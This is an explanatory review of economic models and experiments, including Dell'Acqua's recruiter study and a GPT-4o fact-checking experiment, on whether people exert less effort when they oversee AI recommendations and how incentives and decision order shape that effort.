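# Do people try less hard when they check a machine's decisions? Effort, incentives and the order of human and machine

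## Why the value of checking depends on the machine's error rate and on who acts first

Human oversight means having a person catch or correct an automated system's errors. For example, someone who dictates a text message reads it over before sending it, because the phone sometimes writes "can" for "can't". How closely they read depends on how often the phone makes mistakes. They read every message properly if the phone garbles one in three, but only glance at most messages if it hasn't made a mistake in months.

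Hospitals, content platforms and software companies rely on the same arrangement with far more at stake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives the usual reason for using it with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks without step-by-step instructions. Nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release cannot cover them all, and somebody has to judge what the agent does while it runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from a human *on* the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Approving each decision gives the tightest control, but it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume of cases is high.

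An *overseer* is a person whose task is to catch or correct an automated system's errors. The overseer contributes *effort*, which is the attention, time or investigation that a person puts into a judgment. Employers can rarely see this effort. A log records that a reviewer clicked "approve" at 10:42, but not whether the reviewer read anything first.

The value of checking also depends on who acts first. In a *human last* arrangement, such as dictation, the machine produces something and the person reviews it. Typing with autocorrect is *human first*, because the person decides on the spelling and the machine then reviews or overrules it.

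### Hidden effort

Economists call the basic difficulty *moral hazard*: people put in less effort than others want when nobody can observe it. The Nobel Prize's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), a popular account of contract theory, explains it with car insurance. Fully insured drivers have less reason to be careful because their interests differ from the insurer's and the insurer cannot watch them. The problem would disappear if the insurer could see every careless act and refuse to pay for it, or if drivers were just as careful with cover as without.

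A closely related idea is *free-riding*, which means saving one's own effort because one expects another person or machine to do the work. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes what happens when several people keep one system running and only their combined effort counts, as when builders all add to a single city wall. Each wants the wall to stand but would rather someone else built it. In equilibrium, the person with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work and the rest do none, unless their ratios are identical.

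A machine's help can lead people to try less hard. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* gives possible examples: drivers who get lazy about checking their mirrors, investors who research fewer alternatives, and human resource managers who put less effort into finding outstanding candidates. In this report, *effort crowd-out* means a fall in human effort caused by a machine's help. The term applies whether or not the joint result of human and machine gets worse, and whether the person is responding sensibly to the stakes or has run out of attention.

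### The human-last benchmark

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a simple model of the human-last arrangement. In its running example, data labelling, a model proposes a label and a paid annotator, the overseer, accepts or corrects it. The machine's *error rate*, p, is the probability that its output on a case is wrong. The overseer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, where 0 means submitting the machine's output unchanged, and bears an effort cost c(e). The *catch probability*, q(e), is the probability that an overseer exerting effort e notices and corrects a machine error. A mistake reaches the final output only if the machine makes it and the overseer misses it, so the final error rate is p(1 − q(e)).

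Now suppose the overseer loses an amount B whenever an error gets through. B might be a forfeited bonus, a reprimand or a bad conscience. The overseer's expected cost per case is then

p(1 − q(e))B + c(e).

A little more effort raises the catch probability by q′(e), which is worth p·B·q′(e), and it costs c′(e). The overseer therefore adds effort up to the point where

p·B·q′(e) = c′(e).

The error rate multiplies only the left side, so halving it halves the value of each minute of checking to the overseer but doesn't change the effort that minute takes.

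Suppose the catch probability equals effort, q(e) = e, and effort costs ½ke², so each extra bit of care is harder than the last. (Yin and colleagues use the same functions in an example, with k = 1.) The condition then becomes e = pB/k, capped at 1. To illustrate, I use the hypothetical values B = 100 and k = 10.

| Machine's error rate | Effort | Errors that get through (share of all cases) | Expected loss | Cost of effort | Total | Total with no checking |
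|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

When the machine errs in 10% of cases, the overseer checks everything with full care and catches every error. With a machine that errs half as often, the overseer checks less carefully, and 2.5% of cases come out wrong. The upgrade is still an improvement, even though the final error rate is higher, because the total of losses and effort falls from 5 to 3.75. With a machine that errs in 1% of cases, the total falls to 0.95. More errors get through with either of these machines than with the worst one, but this is still the best anyone could do with the tools available. At a 1% error rate, full checking would take 5 units of effort to prevent an expected loss of 1.

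None of that depends on the particular curves. As long as the overseer bears the entire loss, a better machine can never raise the total, because the overseer could work as hard as before and get a lower total. The overseer would change their effort only if doing so lowered the total further.

The last two columns also show that checking quickly loses value as the error rate falls. At a 10% error rate, the overseer's work saves 5 per case, net of effort. At 5% it saves 1.25, and at 1% it saves 0.05. In this example the saving is proportional to the square of the error rate, because as errors become rarer, the overseer also looks less hard for them.

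An average error rate can therefore mislead. A machine might err in 5% of cases overall but make all its errors in one recognisable half of the work, where it errs 10% of the time. The overseer can then check that half with full care and ignore the rest, which brings the total to 2.5 per case instead of 3.75 and lets no errors through. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* similarly concludes from research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that organisations do better with AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others than with uniformly reliable AI.

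*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes an effect of this kind in more worrying language. It models a worker whose output depends on the sum of skill, effort and AI assistance. When the assistance sometimes fails, making it more proficient without making it more reliable can lower expected output, because the worker puts in less of the effort that would have made up for the failures. This happens if the returns to extra input diminish fast enough, and a customer who sees only the output has reason to mind. But the worker in the model maximises output minus the cost of effort, and that difference cannot fall when the tool gets better, because the worker could keep effort unchanged and produce at least as much. The paradox therefore concerns only output, which corresponds to the "errors that get through" column rather than the "total" column.

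*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) treats an all-or-nothing version of the choice, in which a person either takes the AI's answer or works the case out alone. With a reward γ for a correct decision, a penalty β for a wrong one and an effort cost λ, the person accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose the human is right 90% of the time and the AI 85%, γ + β is 100, and the effort of thinking is equivalent to losing 10. The right side is then 80%, which is below the AI's 85%, so the person defers to a machine that is less accurate than they are. The paper calls this overreliance and a "structural misalignment". That seems right only if more is at stake than the 100 the person feels. If nothing else is at stake, deferring is sensible, because thinking independently gains 5 on average and loses 10 in effort.

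### When the overseer bears only part of the loss

A reviewer who approves a wrong decision may get a reprimand, while the customer or patient usually takes most of the harm. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates a standard result from the economist Bengt Holmström. An agent who receives only a share of the joint return weighs effort against that share, and so puts in too little effort.

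This example uses the same illustrative numbers, except that the overseer bears 50 of the 100 lost to each error. Effort becomes 5p, again capped at 1. The right-hand column shows the total if the overseer bore the whole loss.

| Machine's error rate | Effort | Errors that get through | Total cost to everyone | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 3.75% | 6.56 | 5 |
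| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 6.25 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3.75% | 4.06 | 3.75 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Cutting the machine's error rate from 20% to 15% raises the total of effort and losses from 5 to about 6.56, so a better machine can do harm even when everyone acts sensibly. The overseer's share, which is the effort plus half of the losses, falls from 5 to 4.69, while everybody else goes from losing nothing to losing about 1.88 per case. The total doesn't fall back below 5 until the error rate drops below about 6.7%. The problem shrinks as the error rate falls further, and at 1% it hardly matters who bears the loss because there are so few errors left to catch.

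*Efficient slackening* is the fall in effort that an overseer would choose even if they bore the whole loss, and *shirking* is any further fall. At a 15% error rate the efficient effort is still 1, so the drop to 0.75 is all shirking. At 5% the efficient effort is 0.5, so if an overseer supplies 0.25, the fall from 1 to 0.5 is efficient slackening and the rest is shirking.

An overseer's effort level isn't enough to distinguish effort crowd-out from shirking. An overseer whose effort is 0.5 might face a 5% error rate and bear the full loss from missed errors, in which case 0.5 is the right level. Or they might face a 10% error rate and bear half the loss, in which case 0.5 is half of what it should be. If people in an experiment try less hard when the machine is better, that is effort crowd-out. Calling it shirking also requires knowing how large the loss is and who bears it.

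*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches the same dividing line with a richer model, in which a worker chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to verify the result. Access to AI can lower the worker's value to the institution if the institution has more at stake than the worker, but not if their stakes are identical. In the parameter values used for the paper's figures, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and a worker acting alone succeeds 75% of the time. A worker who values avoiding the labour at 1 and cannot spot AI errors will do the task by hand if the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker hands the task over, because the saved labour now outweighs the slightly lower chance of success. The improvement in the AI therefore lowers the task success rate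 from 75% to 70% and the worker's value to the institution from 7.2 to 6.2. For a worker who verifies well, AI raises that value in the model.

In that model, behaviour changes abruptly, not gradually as in the benchmark above. Tiny differences in skill determine whether people do the work themselves or delegate it without checking. Huang and colleagues also relax the assumption that workers know how good the AI is. Workers who overestimate it delegate more, and quality falls in a wider range of cases. The benchmark makes a similar assumption, that the overseer knows p, but a real overseer has to guess it from experience.

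One textbook remedy is a fine. Varian shows that a fine equal to the costs a failure imposes on others restores the best level of effort, if it is charged to whoever can prevent the failure at the lowest cost. In the example, the overseer would be charged a further 50 for each error. Employers can seldom impose such fines, and models of employment commonly assume *limited liability*, meaning that a worker's pay can fall to zero but the worker cannot be fined. That leaves rewards, and rewards for vigilance get more expensive as errors get rarer.

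Machines can also change how hard it is to do a job well, which the benchmark holds fixed. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. A firm must then offer a larger bonus to make careful work worth the worker's while. Some firms instead redesign the job around passable work, and in some cases both worker and firm end up worse off than without the AI. This result depends heavily on the assumption about how much easier AI makes each kind of work. Fahn and colleagues base it on studies of writing and customer support, in which AI helped weaker workers most. Checking a machine's output is a different kind of task, so the assumption may not apply to it.

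### The human-first benchmark

Now reverse the order. The person decides, and a machine then reviews the decision and catches a human error with probability m. An error that slips past the machine costs the human B, as before. An error that the machine catches does no outside damage, but it may still cost the human something, D: embarrassment, a mark on the record, an argument with whoever the correction hurts. An error therefore costs the human, on average,

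(1 − m)B + mD,

and the return to accuracy is proportional to that sum. Without the machine it would be proportional to B. Comparing the two gives a very simple condition. The machine strengthens the motive for care if D exceeds B and weakens it if D falls short of B. The quality of the machine has no say in the direction. It sets only the size of the effect.

In another example, a person who makes no effort errs in 5% of cases, and effort e reduces this rate to 5% × (1 − e). The cost of effort is the same as before, B is again 100, and the machine catches 80% of errors.

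| Cost to the human of a caught error (D) | Average cost of an error | Effort | Human's own error rate | Errors left after the machine's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 100 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 20 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 60 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 140 | 0.7 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

When a caught error costs nothing, the machine is a safety net and the person leans on it. Effort falls by four fifths and the person's own error rate nearly doubles. Fewer errors survive all the same, because the machine removes more than the person adds. (It need not turn out so well. If careless work produced errors in 10% of cases, the person working alone would make none, while person and machine together would let through 1.6%.)

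When D, the sting of being exposed, is zero, the machine's miss rate, 1 − m, affects a human who goes first much as its error rate, p, affects a human who goes last. When D is above zero, the order matters. A better machine makes exposure rarer for a human who goes last and skips the check, because that person is exposed only if the machine erred. It makes exposure more likely for a human who goes first, because the machine is what exposes their mistakes. Whether the sting is ever large enough to matter is an empirical question. In professional tennis, at least, *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that umpires' first calls became less accurate once a camera system could publicly reverse them.

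The benchmark also assumes that the machine never overrules a correct decision. If it sometimes does, being overruled will embarrass careful people as well as careless ones, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

Effort also depends on who has the final word, which is slightly different from who goes first. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study a person who spends effort looking for a good project while an AI finds one with probability E. If the AI has the final word, the person's discovery counts only when the AI finds nothing, whereas it always counts if the person has the final word. In the paper's simplest version, the person's effort is 1 − E when the AI decides and 1 − βE when the person does, where β, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person likes the AI's choice. With E at 0.8 and β at 0.5, effort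 is 0.2 when the AI decides and 0.6 when the person does. Having the final word raises the person's effort more the less they like the AI's choice, and makes no difference when β is 1.

In both arrangements, the person puts in less effort as the AI improves, which may leave the employer worse off. When the AI has authority and succeeds half the time, the employer gets three quarters of the payoff the person would have delivered alone, even if the employer is perfectly happy with whatever the person picks. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may rationally choose a less reliable AI even when a more reliable one is available.

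All of these models describe people who can choose how attentive to be, but attention can also fail for reasons unrelated to incentives. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experimental studies, finds complacency where other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts too, and simple practice does not cure it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, may come from habit or overload as easily as from calculation. An overseer affected in this way, such as an airport screener late in a long run of harmless bags, may want very much to catch the error and still miss it. In the benchmark's terms, q(e) stays low however hard the person tries, so raising B increases the loss from a miss without making a miss much less likely.

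## Recruiters given a better or a worse AI

If checking loses value as a machine improves, people with an accurate AI should check its advice less than people with a poor one. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) by randomly giving professional recruiters AI advice of different quality. He concluded that recruiters with a better AI judged candidates less accurately than those with a worse one.

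This early result comes from a study that is still a working paper. Jason Collins described it as unpublished in *Human-AI collaboration* in December 2024, and *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later summary from the HBS AI Institute, Dell'Acqua's institution, still cites the 2022 version. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, successful or failed.

### The task and the four groups

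Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters decided whether to offer each candidate an interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so every decision had a known right answer. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal sections of each CV, and the site recorded their clicks and the time they took.

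One group worked without AI. The other three received recommendations from a "bad AI" that was right about 75% of the time, a "good AI" that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that returned the true answer. The bad and good AIs came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers wrote algorithms to predict the maths scores. The good AI was the best of these algorithms, and the bad AI combined two middling ones.

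The instructions stated how accurate each AI was. Recruiters judged four candidates alone and then eight with their AI, learning after each decision whether they had been right. They got no feedback on the remaining 32 decisions, and their accuracy on these determined a bonus of $0 to $20. They were also paid for an hour at their usual rate, which averaged $40.25. Dell'Acqua dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 people and 5,184 decisions.

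### What the recruiters did

The figures below add each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

| Group | AI's own accuracy | Agreed with AI | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | Seconds per résumé | Clicks per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Bad AI | 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| Good AI | 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
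| Perfect AI | over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The bad AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points (standard error 1.5) and the good AI raised it by 2.1 (standard error 1.4). The one-point difference has a p-value of 0.52, so a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time if the two AIs were equally helpful. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 points in the good AI's favour to 4 points in the bad AI's.

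Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the high-quality AI scored slightly higher than those without any.

Dell'Acqua's main finding is based on the confidence-weighted score. Recruiters got 10 if they were extremely confident and right, 1 if they were extremely confident and wrong, and something in between if they were less confident. Recruiters given the bad AI scored 0.21 points higher than those given the better one, with a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy. Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance.

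This score can rise even if decisions don't improve. Someone who is right 75% of the time gains half a point on average for each step up the five-step confidence scale. A slight increase in confidence among recruiters with the bad AI, perhaps because they had thought for longer, could account for most of the 0.21.

Dell'Acqua also uses the random assignment to the good or bad AI to estimate how following an AI more often affects recruiters' accuracy. Following the AI more often is associated with a lower confidence-weighted score, though the result is significant only at the 10% level. This method works only if the type of AI affects accuracy solely through how often recruiters follow it, but the type of AI also affects how good the advice is.

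Recruiters agreed with the bad AI on only 53% of candidates, which is puzzling. If they had ignored it and made their own decisions, which were right 72% of the time, they would have agreed with it on about 61%, assuming their errors were unrelated to the AI's. Given their accuracy with the AI, 53% agreement would mean that they corrected about 95% of its mistakes and overruled about 31% of its correct recommendations. It's hard to believe that people who got more than a quarter of candidates wrong on their own were so good at spotting the AI's mistakes. Perhaps the AI was not right on exactly 75% of these candidates, or perhaps the paper's measure of following is stricter than it looks.

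According to the abstract, recruiters with the bad AI also learned to work with it and improved. The paper's comparison of the first and second halves of the main task doesn't support this. The bad AI's benefit was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second, while the good AI's rose from 1.9 to 2.5. Recruiters without AI improved too, from 70.9% to 73.8%. The extra time that the bad AI's users spent did fall, from 12.5 seconds per résumé to 7.8.

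According to the paper, experienced recruiters account for most of the bad AI's benefit. They gained 3.1 points from it, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters, but the standard errors are 1.7 and 2.6, so the two groups may not really differ.

### Did recruiters with the good AI slacken?

The study's most solid result is that recruiters with the bad AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the good AI (p < 0.01).

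But recruiters with the good AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI at all. The difference of 1.4 seconds is smaller than its standard error. The time data therefore show no clear sign of effort crowd-out. They show that a mediocre AI made people slow down. (Some crowd-out could still be hiding in these totals, because recruiters with an AI also had its recommendation to read and may have spent less time on the CV itself.)

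It's also unclear how recruiters with the bad AI spent the extra time. Clicks hardly differed between the groups, so these recruiters didn't uncover noticeably more of each CV. They may have been checking in the usual sense, by reading the same material more carefully, or they may just have been unsure what to do when a mediocre AI disagreed with them.

The pay suggests that working quickly made financial sense in every group. If the bonus rose in a straight line with accuracy, each extra correct decision was worth about 62 cents. Ten more seconds on a résumé cost a typical recruiter about 11 cents of time, so they were worth spending only if they raised the chance of a correct decision by about 18 percentage points. Nothing in the study had that large an effect, not even the perfect AI. Freelancers also care about pleasing clients, though, which may be why they didn't simply click through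 the résumés.

### Why a better AI could lower joint accuracy

Dell'Acqua's model shows how a better AI could make the final decisions worse. A candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. If the AI's precision is a, good candidates' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1), which is concentrated near 1, and bad candidates' scores follow a·(1−s)^(a−1), which is concentrated near 0. At a = 1 the scores carry no information, and as a grows the two groups' scores approach complete separation.

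The recruiter uses the score to work out the probability P that the candidate is good. If good and bad candidates are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)).

The recruiter can now either follow the score, which costs nothing but is sometimes wrong, or investigate at a cost C, which always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so investigating is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong without it is at least C. This is the case when P lies between C and 1 − C.

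Raising the AI's precision has two effects. Each score becomes more informative, so fewer of the recommendations the recruiter would have trusted anyway are wrong. But more scores also become extreme enough to trust, so the recruiter stops investigating some candidates they would otherwise have judged perfectly. If the second effect is larger, accuracy falls.

The example below sets C at 0.1 and uses the model's formulas. The last column counts each wrong decision as 1 and each investigation as 0.1.

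| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates investigated | Wrong decisions | Total cost per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 9.0 |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% | 6.5 |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.5 |

Replacing an AI that is 75% accurate with one that is 85% accurate raises the share of wrong decisions from 1.0% to 1.6%. The recruiter is still better off, as in the human-last benchmark, and the employer has reason to complain only if it has more at stake than the recruiter.

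Dell'Acqua also proves that distrust helps in this model. A recruiter who underestimates the AI investigates more often, and investigating always gives the right answer. He acknowledges that this assumption rules out cases in which an overconfident person overrides a more accurate AI.

### The AI alone beat the pairs

Those cases seem to have been common in the experiment. Recruiters working alone were right 72.3% of the time, less often than either AI. Collins points out that the good AI would have scored 85% on its own, compared with 74.4% for recruiters using it. Recruiters with the bad AI did about as well as the bad AI alone.

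The agreement and accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how recruiters lost the good AI's advantage. Out of every 100 candidates, the AI misjudged 15. Recruiters corrected about 8 of these mistakes but overruled the AI on about 18 candidates it had judged correctly. They therefore lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, and would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI. Even recruiters whose instructions put their AI's accuracy above 99% overruled it about 15% of the time.

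Other experiments find the same pattern, and people can make the mistakes they describe without being lazy. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants in the treatment group more often rejected advice they knew to be 85% accurate and kept their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. They spent no less time on these decisions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that this second mistake, called correlation neglect, can make an informative AI harmful. For example, someone who has read the same CV as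 the AI may treat its agreement as new evidence, even though it is mostly based on the same information.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed 106 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, so the recruiters' result is fairly typical.

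### Who should have the final say

Dell'Acqua's recruiters always made the final decision. Athey and colleagues ask when an employer should want a person to have that authority. Their examples include a truck driver who might route a trip through a friend's town and a hiring manager who might discriminate. Both may know things the AI doesn't, but their goals don't fully match the employer's.

In their model, the AI looks for the employer's favourite project and the person looks for their own. The employer's favourite is worth 1 to the employer and the person's is worth α, which is between 0 and 1 and is high when the employer and the person have similar tastes. E is again the AI's chance of success, and e is both the person's effort and their chance of success. The employer gets E + (1 − E)eα when the AI decides and eα + (1 − e)E when the person does.

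Letting the person decide means sometimes getting the wrong project, but it makes the person search harder. If the AI succeeds 30% of the time and the person cares little for its choices (β = 0.2), effort in the model's simplest version is 0.7 when the AI decides and 0.94 when the person does. With α at 0.9, the employer gets 0.74 if the AI decides and 0.86 if the person does, so the person should have the final say. With α at 0.5, the AI should have the final say, because the employer then gets 0.55 instead of 0.49.

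The person tries less hard as the AI improves, and this also affects which AI the employer should want. When α is 0.9, the employer gets 0.9 without any AI, because the person searches with full effort. Putting an AI in charge that succeeds 44% of the time reduces this to 0.72. The employer does better than with no AI only if the AI succeeds more than 89% of the time. An employer who can't get an AI that good would rather have a much worse one, or none.

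These numbers depend on the assumptions that the person always finds a project when working alone and that effort falls quickly as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues prove that the employer always prefers a better AI if effort responds weakly enough or if the person's tastes differ enough from the employer's.

An employer might want a biased AI. If the person makes the final decision and the AI sometimes recommends projects that the person particularly dislikes, the person searches harder to avoid getting the AI's choice. Athey and colleagues call such a system "antagonistic AI". It benefits the employer only if the bad recommendations hurt the person sufficiently more than they hurt the employer. The bias doesn't make the person search harder when the AI makes the final decision, because the person's search then matters only when the AI has found nothing.

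### Should anyone deliberately use a weaker AI?

Several other models also suggest that a better AI can lead people to try less hard. Aouad and colleagues describe a case in which workers make full effort until the AI's reliability crosses a threshold. Their effort then drops abruptly, and productivity falls. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) finds that an employer may prefer an AI that occasionally does not do its work.

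However, a weaker AI is the best choice only if the person's investigation adds something the AI lacks and the person's effort drops sharply as the AI improves. There also has to be some reason not to let the better AI decide alone, and no cheaper way to keep the person attentive, such as a larger bonus.

The recruiting experiment doesn't meet the first condition, because the good AI alone beat every group except the one with the perfect AI. Choosing the bad AI over the good one would have raised accuracy by at most about a point and taken about 60% more of the recruiters' time. Using the good AI without recruiters would have raised accuracy by ten points and taken none of their time.

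Collins notes that the instructions varied the description of the AI along with the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the bad AI had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers. Recruiters could hardly have discovered the difference in eight practice rounds, in which the good AI would make about 1.2 mistakes and the bad AI 2. If the wording kept people alert, a firm that must keep a person in charge could use the better AI and describe it more modestly. Collins also expects that the difference in recruiters' accuracy wouldn't replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in the time they spent.

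Dell'Acqua suggests customising AI to keep people engaged, and also mentions stronger incentives. The closest later test is a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025). *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports that AI does crowd out human effort, but too weakly to justify withholding information from the AI.

The experiment also covers only a narrow kind of oversight. The recruiters worked for at most an hour or so, on CVs with little detail, for a client they might never hear from again. They predicted a test score from survey data, a kind of task at which statistical models usually beat people. A recruiter who has spoken to the candidate, or who knows that the team already has three people with the same skills, has information that an AI can't get from a CV. MIT Sloan, summarising the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, reports that combinations of people and AI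 work best on tasks where people alone outperform the AI. Slackening would do more harm on such tasks than it did here, and we can't tell from this experiment how much people would slacken.

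## Fact-checkers who eased off, but only a little

Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how often their AI was right overall, but not which of its recommendations were likely to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in which the AI gave a probability for every case, so people could save their effort for the doubtful ones. People did ease off when the AI was confident, but this reduced their accuracy very little, and by less than overruling the AI did.

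### The task

Agarwal and colleagues recruited US adults through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 factual statements. That September, 2,000 different people each judged 40. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims based on Wikipedia passages, which annotators wrote and other annotators labelled true or false. About 65% of the statements used were true.

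Participants saw the statement, the AI's probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for entering their own probability. An answer above 50% counted as "true". They learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning a further $20.

The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and compared the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false". They then calibrated these scores by grouping statements with similar scores and replacing each score with the share of the group that was true, so about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true.

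The researchers measured effort in three ways: the time spent on a statement, whether the participant clicked the search link, and whether they reported using an outside source. None of them measures concentration, since someone who kept a page open for a minute may not have been reading it.

### A curve that describes the human

The analysis rests on a single curve, V(x), which is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated AI assessment x. The curve already reflects what people know, how they misjudge evidence and how much they reduce their effort, so a designer doesn't need to model each one separately. Economists call such a summary a *sufficient statistic* because the best design depends on nothing else about the people.

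These are some of the values from the first stage. Someone who simply follows the AI answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" otherwise, and is right with probability max(x, 1−x).

| AI's assessment (x) | People who see it, V(x) | Simply following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

If V(x), the accuracy of people who see the AI's assessment x, is below the AI's own accuracy, max(x, 1−x), the designer should automate the case. People did worse than the AI whenever its assessment was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between.

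The shape of the curve also determines how much people should see. Suppose there are 100 statements, of which the AI puts 42 at 24% and 58 at 81%. The average is 57%. If people see only that average, they get V(57%), or 64 statements, right. If they see each assessment, they get 42 × 0.73 + 58 × 0.79, or about 76, right. (Following the AI would give 42 × 0.76 + 58 × 0.81, or about 79, so the best design for these statements leaves people out.)

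Showing the assessments helps because V is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never runs below it. Replacing two assessments with their average lowers the average V from that line to the curve, so no scheme for hiding or coarsening the AI's assessments can do better than showing them in full. Agarwal and colleagues tested for convexity and found no evidence against it (p = 0.96).

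If the curve is convex, there is also no case for deliberately making the AI weaker. A more informative AI's assessments are spread further towards 0% and 100%, and that can't lower average accuracy.

All this assumes that accuracy depends only on x. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that this assumption typically fails when people and the AI share information. Suppose a person has exactly the same information as the AI, and the AI's assessment is 50%. If the assessment is 50% because the AI has no idea, the person has no idea either. But if the designer blended statements the AI is sure are true with statements it is sure are false and reported the average, the person knows every answer. In this experiment the overlap in information was small. The correlation between the AI's assessments and those of people working without it was 0.20 among false statements and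 0.13 among true ones.

### How far effort fell

In the second stage, each participant worked under five arrangements in random order. In one, they saw the AI's assessment of every statement, and in another, they knew only that about 65% of statements were true.

| | Without the AI's assessment | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per statement | 48.3 | 44.6 |
| Clicked the search link | 41.8% | 37.2% |
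| Reported using an outside source | 69.4% | 63.0% |

These are falls of 8% to 11%, so the AI crowded out some effort, mostly when it was confident. Seeing its assessment cut the time people spent by about 7 seconds when the assessment was above 75% and 4 seconds when it was below 25%, but by only 1 second in between.

In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on statements the AI put at 100% than on those it put at 50%. This looks like a bigger effect, but not all of it comes from people trying less hard. Statements the AI is confident about also seem to be slightly easier for people, who would check some of them faster anyway.

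The average effect is also less certain than it looks in the table. In the first arrangement each participant met, where nothing could carry over from an earlier one, people without the AI's assessment were 0.2 seconds *faster* than people with it. The standard error is 2.4 seconds, so this comparison is consistent with either no effect or the 3.7 seconds in the table.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants' own information would have given the right answer without the AI. Their reduced effort lowered this rate by 0.1 percentage points on average (standard error 0.2). The largest fall was 2.7 points, on statements the AI rated as probably false. The estimate assumes that time, clicks and reported sources capture all the effort that matters, so it would miss people who spent just as long on the page but thought less.

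Most of this drop in effort looks efficient. Agarwal and colleagues also built a statistical classifier that combined participants' answers with the AI's assessments as well as possible. Where the AI was confident, the classifier did no better than the AI alone, so participants' work added nothing measurable. They could have stopped checking those statements altogether, as long as they followed the AI.

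### Too much faith in their own searches

The fact-checkers often didn't follow the AI. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

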